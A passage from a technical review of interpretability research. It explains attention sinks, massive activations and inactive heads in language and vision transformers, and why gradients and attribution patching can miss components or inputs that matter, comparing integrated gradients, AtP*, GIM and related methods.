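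Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training small models of about 60 million parameters. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. They then gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero, so attending to it added nothing to the head's output. In that model, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, and the model predicted text as well as the ordinary one. When they instead gave the extra key a value vector with a large norm, the sinks mostly moved back to the first token. This is strong evidence that sinks form because they let heads place attention somewhere without changing their output.

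An attention head with a sink may still be active on other text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) first showed this in a one-layer transformer. The model had to predict characters from fixed probabilities, except after any of three trigger characters, when it had to copy the character before the trigger. Its only attention head attended to the character to copy when the current character was a trigger, and to the first token otherwise. Removing the head ruined the copying but not the other predictions.

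A similar head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model clearly worse on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. A researcher who recorded the head only on Wikipedia text would have wrongly concluded that it always attends mostly to the first token, because the dataset contained no code.

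Guo and colleagues also explain how sinks become so extreme. If a head works best when it adds nothing, training moves its attention towards a token with a short value vector. The more attention that token gets, the more its value vector adds to the output, so training shortens the vector further. In their small model, replacing the softmax with a ReLU, which lets all attention weights be zero, prevented this cycle.

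### Massive activations

Tokens that serve as sinks often have a few enormous values in their residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 activations of a short text at one layer of Llama 2 7B. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median size of 0.2. The massive values always appeared in the same two dimensions, on the first token and on the first period or line break.

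These values hardly vary between texts, so the researchers tested setting them to zero or to their average. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37% and left the model unable to predict text at all, while using the averages changed nothing measurable. The massive activations are therefore pinned in the same sense as unit B, and the model depends on the constant they supply.

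These activations saturate the normalization that follows, not the residual stream itself, which has no upper limit. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries. Two are 2,600 and 1,500, and the rest have size 0.5. Normalization scales the vector to length 64, which shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.01. Without the two large entries, they would have size 1. Later blocks therefore receive almost the same vector from this token in every text.

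Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the sink tokens added nearly the same vector to a layer's attention output at every position and in different texts. So some heads with sinks may add a small constant vector instead of doing nothing.

Massive activations appear abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which their direction stays stable. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token and the length of that token's vector jump at about the same layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token is affected. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, these maps turn the token's vector h towards a particular direction s. A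 feed-forward block then adds roughly λ(s·h)² to a few dimensions, where λ is very large. In seven models, at least 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. Late blocks add values of the opposite sign, so recording only the final layer would miss the massive activations.

### Removing sinks and massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design or training each time:

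| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Tanh-like function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

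A gate that multiplies a head's output can switch the head off directly. Most sinks disappeared when the gate could respond to the text, but a fixed gate changed little, which suggests that heads use sinks to switch off on only some inputs. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that models with input-dependent gates showed no sinks after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

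Attention sinks also become less common when the attention weights don't have to sum to 1. Gu and colleagues trained billion-parameter models with separate sigmoids instead of a softmax. The share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, although the model predicted text slightly worse (a loss of 3.10 instead of 3.07).

The table also shows that sinks and massive activations can be reduced independently. Changing the normalization removed most of the massive values but left the sinks in place. Training without short contexts removed most sinks, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this second result to mean that sinks mainly help attention heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough.

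In a model that already has both massive activations and attention sinks, the sinks can still depend on the massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes lowering a single number in the first token's vector in Llama-3.2-1B from 8.8 to −7.5, just before the block that creates the massive values. This removed the massive values, and the average attention on the first token in the next block fell from 89% to 46%. The result doesn't contradict the training experiments, because a model trained without massive activations can learn another way to form sinks, while a model that is already trained can't change its weights to compensate.

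Looking for the largest activations is also becoming a less reliable way to find sinks. Some recent models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which requires less computation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sink tokens in these models rank lower and less consistently by activation size than in models that use only ordinary attention.

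### Finding inactive heads

A sink pattern alone doesn't show that a head is inactive, and a head without one may add almost nothing because all its value vectors are short. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways to score inactivity in 14 models. For each score, they zeroed the outputs of the heads it identified as inactive, choosing the heads anew for every input, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

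When heads were scored by their attention to the first token, 4.6% could be removed on average before accuracy fell by more than 1%. With the best of the other scores for each model, 12.2% could be removed. The difference was largest in the OLMo-2 models. In the one trained to follow instructions, the two figures were 1.5% and 19.5%.

This comparison favours the alternatives somewhat, because the researchers picked the best of eleven scores on the same benchmark. But the same score came first in eight of the 14 models, so selection probably explains only part of the gap. That score divides the average length of a head's output by the average for its layer, much like the dormancy score for units. It also gave similar results on three datasets. When heads were scored by attention to the first token instead, those labelled inactive in one OLMo-2 model were concentrated in late layers on MMLU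 but in early layers on a test of physical common sense.

A short output is therefore better evidence of inactivity than a sink, but the 12% figure doesn't measure how many heads are useless. A head that is active on code, like the one Guo and colleagues found, could look inactive throughout a general-knowledge test, and other parts of the network can compensate when a useful head is removed.

### Storage tokens in vision transformers

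Vision transformers split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Researchers often map the attention between patches to see which parts of an image a model relies on. In several models, these maps have bright spots on patches of plain background. Darcet and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) traced the spots to tokens with unusually long vectors. They concluded that the models reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch, the attention maps became smooth and the models did better on other tasks.

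Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations on a few patches in two of the three vision transformers they examined, CLIP and DINOv2. The values were nearly constant across images, although the patches varied. As in language models, setting these values to zero in CLIP greatly reduced accuracy, while setting them to their average made almost no difference. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations appeared on one of the four registers instead of on patches. That register also received most of the attention from the token that summarizes the image.

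To test whether registers store information about the image, they replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Classification accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original in all four model sizes. So the registers seem to work as constants, at least for classification, much like the extra keys in Gu and colleagues' language models.

Darcet and colleagues also had good evidence for their view, because they could classify an image more accurately from one of the unusual patch tokens than from an ordinary one. Both results can be true, since a token can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Darcet and colleagues also tested the patch tokens of models without registers, whereas the other group tested the registers themselves. A more direct comparison would replace only the unusual patch tokens with an average and then test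 tasks other than classification.

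## How can an input matter when its gradient is zero?

A whole network can behave like the tanh unit that switches between its limits, which depends on its inputs but has almost no gradient. When an image classifier gives one class a probability close to 1, a small change to any one pixel may hardly affect the output. A map of the gradients is then nearly blank, even though the output depends on the pixels.

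### What a small gradient measures

For an image, the slopes that gradient attribution uses as scores form a saliency map, in which bright pixels have steep slopes.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) to show how a gradient can understate an input's effect. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993. The slope is 5e^(−5x), which is 5 at x = 0 but only 0.034 at x = 1. Multiplying the slope by the input's value at x = 1 still gives 0.034, so the input's score is about 30 times smaller than the change it produced.

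The small gradient correctly shows that the output is insensitive to small changes in x near x = 1. Lowering x from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output by 0.0044, and the gradient predicts 0.0034. But the gradient doesn't measure how much the output depends on x being 1 instead of 0.

The choice of which output to differentiate can also leave a map nearly blank. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This softmax saturates like the one in an attention head. At a probability of 0.999, the probability's slope with respect to the class's own logit is only about 0.001, so the gradient of the probability can be a thousand times smaller than the gradient of the logit. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) advise users to keep this difference in mind in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*.

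### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up gradients along a path instead of using only the one at the input. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the function above with a baseline of 0, the integral of 5e^(−5α) is 1 − e^(−5) ≈ 0.993, which exactly equals the change in the output.

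The method has a property called *sensitivity*. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients lack this property. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero. The method also has a stronger property, *completeness*, which means the scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′).

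Completeness also provides a check on the calculation. A computer approximates the integral by averaging over a number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300 are enough. In the example, the result should be 0.993. Taking the gradient at the end of each equal step gives 0.034 with one step, 0.58 with five, 0.94 with 50 and 0.98 with 200. The one-step result is the gradient times the input.

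Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and proves four new versions. None of these properties rules out a score of zero for an input that matters.

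### Zeros that integrated gradients can't repair

An input that equals its baseline gets a score of zero, because the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. Zhuo and Ge (2024) show this in *IG²* with a photograph of a Doberman. With a black baseline, the method ignores the black parts of the dog and credits the white background. Sarpong and Commey give a numerical example, the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of ½. A baseline of (1, 0) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, even though setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

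An input can also get zero attribution when it differs from its baseline. Consider max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The two inputs are equal along the path from the baseline, so x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is always zero. Integrated gradients therefore assigns 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. But if x₁ drops to 0, the output is still 2 because of x₂. This doesn't violate sensitivity, which covers only cases where a single feature differs from the baseline.

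Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change, would give 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, where integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit and Shapley values split it equally. They consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. But setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so giving x₂ a score of zero would mislead anyone who wants to know what happens without it.

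A third kind of zero arises when the output rises along the path and then falls back to its starting value. The function 4x(1 − x) is 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, the integrated gradients score at x = 1 must be zero by completeness, but the ordinary gradient there is −4, so it shows a dependence that integrated gradients misses.

### Attributions from flat parts of the path

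Integrated gradients can also assign large scores where the output barely changes. Miglani and colleagues studied three image classifiers on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They split each path from the baseline to the image at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change. In Inception-v3, this point came on average 28% of the way along the path.

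By completeness, the scores from the remaining 72% of the path add up to only 10% of the change in output. But the vector of those scores was about 2.5 times as long as the vector from the first part, and between 1.7 and 1.8 times as long in the other two classifiers. This is possible because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. For example, suppose two pixels rise from 0 to 1, and the output's slopes with respect to them are 3 and −3 over the last 70% of the path. The output stays constant there, but the pixels get scores of 2.1 and −2.1 from that part.

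The scores from the flat part of the path were noisier and ranked the pixels less accurately. Miglani and colleagues tested the rankings by removing pixels in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a more accurate ranking. In Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 for scores from the first part of the path, 0.25 for the whole path and 0.16 for the flat part. They recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path before relying on the total.

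The early part of the path can also cause problems. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a bump in a function of two variables while keeping the input being explained fixed. The integrated gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that input, even though the bump stayed far from the input. In their tests on photographs, most of the attribution accumulated early on the path. This seems to conflict with what Miglani and colleagues found, but the two groups used different measures and different trained weights, so how much attribution accumulates early may depend on the network.

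### Newer path methods

Several methods change the path, or the weight of each point on it, to reduce these problems. Guided IG changes the inputs with the smallest gradients first. Blur IG starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also adds coarse structure before detail, and reports more accurate rankings with little extra computing time.

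Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point, so flat parts of the path contribute little. They say the method keeps the properties of integrated gradients, but its formula doesn't preserve completeness. For 1 − e^(−5x), the formula gives 2.5 instead of 0.993.

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, starts with random images and gradually concentrates them around the real one, using the network's average output at each stage. Most of its scores come from late on the path, close to the real image. Miglani and colleagues discard that part of the path, but averaging over random images probably removes much of the noise there. Reveal-IG takes about seven times as long as integrated gradients on the classifier ResNet-50, and its scores add up to the change in the average output, not in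 the output for the real image.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, instead divide each change in the output among the pixels with a softmax of their squared gradients:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i, and a larger τ spreads the credit more evenly. The paper calls the method ERIG and compares it with IDGI, which uses the squared gradients directly as weights.

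The table compares these methods by insertion and deletion scores. Insertion restores pixels to an empty or blurred image in order of the scores the method gave them and measures how quickly the output rises, while deletion removes them and measures how quickly it falls. Murphy and Shrestha subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, and Myana and colleagues report the two separately. Higher values are better in every column.

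| Method | ResNet-50, insertion minus deletion, pixels ranked by size of score | Same, only positive scores used | ResNet-101, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | not tested |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies) | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.183 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.395 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.381 |
| Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.177 | 0.100 | not tested |
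| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | not tested |
| IDGI | not tested | not tested | 0.492 |
| ERIG | not tested | not tested | 0.489 |

In the ResNet-50 columns, every path method improves on the plain gradient, and Reveal-IG is far ahead when only positive scores count. Guided IG and Blur IG beat integrated gradients on ResNet-50 but lose to it on ResNet-101. SmoothGrad does well only when the sign of the score doesn't matter. The rankings therefore depend on the model and on how the test treats the sign of the scores.

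*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that even for a linear model, which attribution method scores best depends on how the test changes the input. Setting input i to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, so methods that multiply the gradient by the input do best. Adding random noise to the input changes the output by the weight times the noise, so methods that rank by the gradient alone do best. Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data.

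Murphy and Shrestha also tested whether the scores of a random set of pixels predict how the output changes when those pixels are removed. The correlation was 0.02 for integrated gradients and 0.08 for Reveal-IG. A perfect correlation would be 1, so even the best of these maps barely predicts the effect of removing an arbitrary set of pixels.

ERIG's main advantage is stability. Averaged over all the tests, small changes to the image alter its maps about 47 times less than the next-best method's maps. But two of the three stability measures don't adjust for the size of the scores, so a method can do better on them just by dividing the credit among many pixels. On the third measure, ERIG's advantage ranged from 1.4 to 13 times across six ImageNet classifiers.

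The softmax also gives every input some credit, including inputs the network ignores. If the output is simply x₁, the gradients with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, but with the recommended τ of 3, x₂ still gets 42% of the credit. ERIG therefore avoids zeros but can credit inputs that have no effect, so a stable map is not evidence that every highlighted pixel matters.

### Flat, noisy and cancelling gradients

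A saliency map that looks like static has a different cause from one that is blank. In deep networks, the gradient can change almost at random between nearly identical inputs, an effect called gradient shattering. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is a simple illustration. Its graph is almost a straight line, but its slope is 11 at x = 0, zero at about x = 0.00167, and −9 at x = 0.00314.

SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. With random changes of typical size 0.01, the average slope of this function is 1, the correct value. For 1 − e^(−5x), which is nearly flat at x = 1, changes of typical size 0.1 raise the average slope there only from 0.034 to 0.038. Averaging therefore helps with noise but not with saturation, unless the changes are large enough to reach the steep part of the function.

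A zero gradient can also be the sum of large effects that cancel. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat above x = 1. At x = 2 both ReLU units are active, but one raises the output exactly as fast as the other lowers it. Two inactive units would give the same output gradient, so the gradient alone doesn't show which case applies. Gradient scores for internal components have the same problem. Effects can also cancel in the display. If a pixel scores 0.5 for red and −0.5 for blue, a map that adds up the color channels shows nothing there.

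### Flat gradients mistaken for robustness

Researchers studying adversarial examples have already run into this problem. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers usually search for such changes by following the gradient. If the gradient is useless, the search fails and the classifier looks robust.

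Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defenses against adversarial examples and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing or wrong, random, or extremely small or large. When they adapted their search for adversarial examples to these problems, six of the seven defenses failed completely and one failed partly. A classifier trained on adversarial examples didn't have these gradient problems and still classified 47% of the images correctly under attack.

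Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs, which are results that shouldn't occur if the gradient search works properly. For example, a weaker search succeeds where a stronger one fails, random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses, or allowing much larger changes doesn't produce more errors.

Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that this is a mistake because the signs don't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had already cautioned that their list might be incomplete.

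### Comparing the gradient with a finite change

A user who finds a near-zero gradient can check it by changing the input and running the network again. The gradient predicts that the output will change by the gradient times the change in the input. For 1 − e^(−5x), starting from x = 1, the comparison looks like this:

| New value of x | Predicted change in the output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
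| 0.9 | −0.0034 | −0.0044 |
| 0.5 | −0.017 | −0.075 |
| 0 | −0.034 | −0.993 |
| 2 | +0.034 | +0.007 |

The prediction is fairly accurate for the smallest change but far too small for the largest decrease, which is typical of saturation. If the gradient varies widely between neighbouring inputs while larger changes have a steady effect, the gradient is noisy. If no change of any size affects the output, the input probably has no effect by itself in this example, although effects inside the network may still cancel.

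A measure called infidelity applies the same comparison to many random changes and averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual effects. The result depends on which changes the user chooses. For example, replacing part of a photograph with black can produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Trying several replacements, such as a blurred version or a patch from another photograph, makes this problem easier to notice.

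Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that can substitute for each other. In the max(x₁, x₂ − 1) example, setting x₂ to 0 changes nothing and setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 2, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. For images, this is a reason to change whole patches, and some pairs of patches together. A 224 by 224 pixel color image has 150,528 values but only 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so testing every patch once takes 196 runs of the network.

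## Can a component matter when its score or its removal shows no effect?

A gradient can also give a near-zero score to a component inside the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, even though the output depends on it. As with inputs, researchers can check the score by changing the component and running the network again. But this check can also show no effect, because later layers may compensate for the change.

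### Measured and estimated effects

Activation patching measures the change in an output score M, such as the log-probability of the correct next word, when a component's activation goes from a to a + δ:

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching estimates this change from the gradient:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Researchers often rank all components by the size of Δ̂ and then measure only the top ones exactly. Kramár and colleagues point out that the exact measurements expose any estimates that were too high. But an important component with an estimate near zero goes unnoticed, because it ranks too low to be measured.

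### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such false negatives. The first is a saturated attention weight. In the earlier example with scores of 10 and 0, lowering the first score to 0 cuts the first token's weight from nearly 1 to 0.5. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.000045, so the gradient-based estimate of the fall is 0.00045, about a thousand times too small.

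Their fix recomputes the softmax with the patched score, so the change in the attention weight is exact, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every head and token takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

The second cause is cancellation. A component affects the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read what it added. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −5, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.

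For this problem the researchers developed GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers. Each pass blocks the gradient through one layer, and the final score averages the sizes of the resulting estimates:

score = (1/(L − 1)) Σ_ℓ |Δ̂ with layer ℓ blocked|

In the example, if one layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 5, so the average is no longer zero.

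Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching with both repairs, which they call AtP*, on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks which country a city is in. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. For neurons, GradDrop corrected three of the worst misses. Two of these neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so perhaps two indirect paths cancelled instead.

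Different effects cancel on different prompts, so averaging the absolute values of the estimates over many prompts already removes much of this problem. The researchers therefore recommend GradDrop mainly for studying a single pair of prompts.

### A limit on what the ranking missed

Both repairs can still leave important components at the bottom of the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch many random subsets of components, including each component with probability p. They compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. If the components' effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect.

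For example, suppose subsets with a neuron change the output by 0.31 on average, subsets without it by 0.30, and the difference has a standard error of 0.01. Then, with 99% confidence, the neuron's effect is below 0.01 + 2.33 × 0.01 ≈ 0.033. The largest such limit among the unmeasured components applies to all of them, so a researcher can report that the ranking missed no effect larger than that. Testing more subsets usually lowers this limit, much as more tokens lower the bound on how often a silent neuron fires.

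The method depends on effects adding up, and they don't when two components can replace each other. Removing one of them then matters only in subsets where the other is also removed, which are a share p of all subsets. If p is small, both components get a low limit even though removing the pair would change the output a lot.

### Attention that repairs itself

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a simple case of two parts that replace each other. An attention head looks at three tokens with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens have values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values. Removing a score means making it so low that the token's weight becomes zero:

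| Scores removed | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The weights must sum to 1, so removing one score moves its weight to the other token, which has the same value. The output changes only when you remove both scores.

The gradient is zero here too. If z is the output, uⱼ the score of token j, sⱼ its weight and gⱼ the slope of z with respect to that weight, then

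∂z/∂uⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In the example, the slopes g are 1, 1 and 0, so the gradient for the first score is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. Raising the first score takes weight from a token that is worth exactly as much. Edin and colleagues prove a general version. If all tokens with a weight above some small ε have the same slope g, the gradient for each of their scores is at most

ε · sⱼ · Σ |gⱼ − gₖ|

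where the sum runs over the remaining tokens. It vanishes as ε goes to zero.

Saturation isn't the cause, since the softmax is steepest at a weight of 0.5. Recomputing the softmax, as AtP* does, doesn't help, because it would correctly show that patching one score has no effect.

Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. The exact numbers also depend on the thresholds they chose. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently changed the output more than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately.

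Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass so that the gradient approximates the joint effect, without changing the model's output. It computes the softmax gradient as if all scores were half as large, which makes the weights more even. With scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same values as before, the third token's weight rises from 0.009 to 0.063, and the gradient for the first score more than triples.

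GIM also treats the scale of each normalization layer as a constant, and it halves the gradient where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. For example, (4x)(5x) is 180 at x = 3 and its slope there is 120, so the gradient predicts a drop of 3 × 120 = 360 when x goes to 0. The actual drop is 180, which is what the halved gradient predicts.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections responsible for a behavior. GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how much of the model's performance the chosen circuits preserve. The next-best method that ran on every task, which uses integrated gradients, averaged 1.56. The two were about equal on a second measure.

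The softmax change may not explain much of this lead. When the researchers used GIM to find important input words, leaving it out often made little difference. With Llama 3.2 3B on one set of questions, the score was 0.72 with or without the softmax change, but it fell to 0.49 when the normalization scale could vary.

### Errors that come from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang studied how far attribution patching is from the exact single-component effect. They split the error into a part due to curvature and a remainder:

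Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation, so it includes the effect of every later layer. Computing δᵀHδ takes one additional backward pass. Adding half of it to Δ̂ gives a corrected estimate, and comparing it with Δ̂ gives a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

If R is close to 0, the gradient estimate is probably accurate. If it is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

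In the saturated attention example, where the true change is −0.5, R is 5, a clear warning. But the correction only moves the estimate from −0.00045 to −0.0027, because the slope and the curvature are both tiny in a flat region. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into several steps and compute the slope and curvature at each one. With five steps, the estimate is −0.45.

If the estimate is exactly zero, R would require dividing by zero. Zhang and Wang set it to infinity, so the component always gets flagged. They then use a limit on the absolute error:

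|error| ≤ ½|δᵀHδ| + L₃‖δ‖³/6

where L₃ limits how quickly the curvature changes along the way. This limit assumes a smooth function, which excludes ReLU. The unit ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 has zero slope and zero curvature, so the one-step correction adds nothing when a patch raises x₁ to 3. Five steps give 0.8, and the true change is 1.

The next table shows the error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, on the five components with the largest true effects. In the name task, a sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and then describes John handing something to someone. The model has to name the recipient, "Mary".

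| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on names in two of the three models, but most of the error remains on facts. In Pythia 410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. Integrated gradients was about as accurate as five steps where the researchers could run both, but they estimate it would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model.

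One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The head's R was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

The score gives many false alarms. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. This included 89% of the components with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. This is probably acceptable for a researcher worried about false negatives, since a false alarm only requires an extra measurement.

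Zhang and Wang criticize AtP* and GIM for correcting only the nonlinearity next to the component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole later network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%. This is good evidence against using local curvature, but AtP* doesn't use it, and Zhang and Wang don't include AtP* in their comparison of methods.

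GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, measured against the effect of patching one component at a time. However, GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several components together. In the attention example with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, patching one component has no effect, so any nonzero score would count as an error.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

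In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use the fact that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. They measure a small sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates. If the estimates in the sample are typically 0.02 too low, for instance, they change an unmeasured component's estimate from 0 to 0.02. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

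A shared correction can't find the one important component among thousands with estimates near zero. The version for many prompts is more likely to find it, because a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and measure the components with the largest expected errors, even if their current estimates are small. On factual prompts, learned corrections also reduced the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%, without exact measurements on the new prompts.

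### Backup heads and later layers that compensate

Exact measurements can also miss a component that matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Several "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads began to copy the name instead. These backup heads normally contribute little to this task, so removing one alone would make it look unimportant. Their presence also hides part of the name movers' importance.

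McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They distinguished two effects of removing a layer's output. The direct effect is measured with the rest of the network held fixed, while the total effect includes how later layers react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because removing a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

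When the researchers removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's preferred answer than before. Some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering that answer's score now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Removing a component can have a total effect of exactly zero through two mechanisms. Suppose a component passes on an input u, and a later component adds something to it. If the later component always subtracts what the first one wrote, the output is 0 with or without the first component, because its contribution never reaches the output. If the later component adds u only when the first one is missing, the output is u in both cases, because the later component replaces the missing contribution. Removal has zero effect under either mechanism,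 so a researcher has to look at what the later component does in the intact network to distinguish them.

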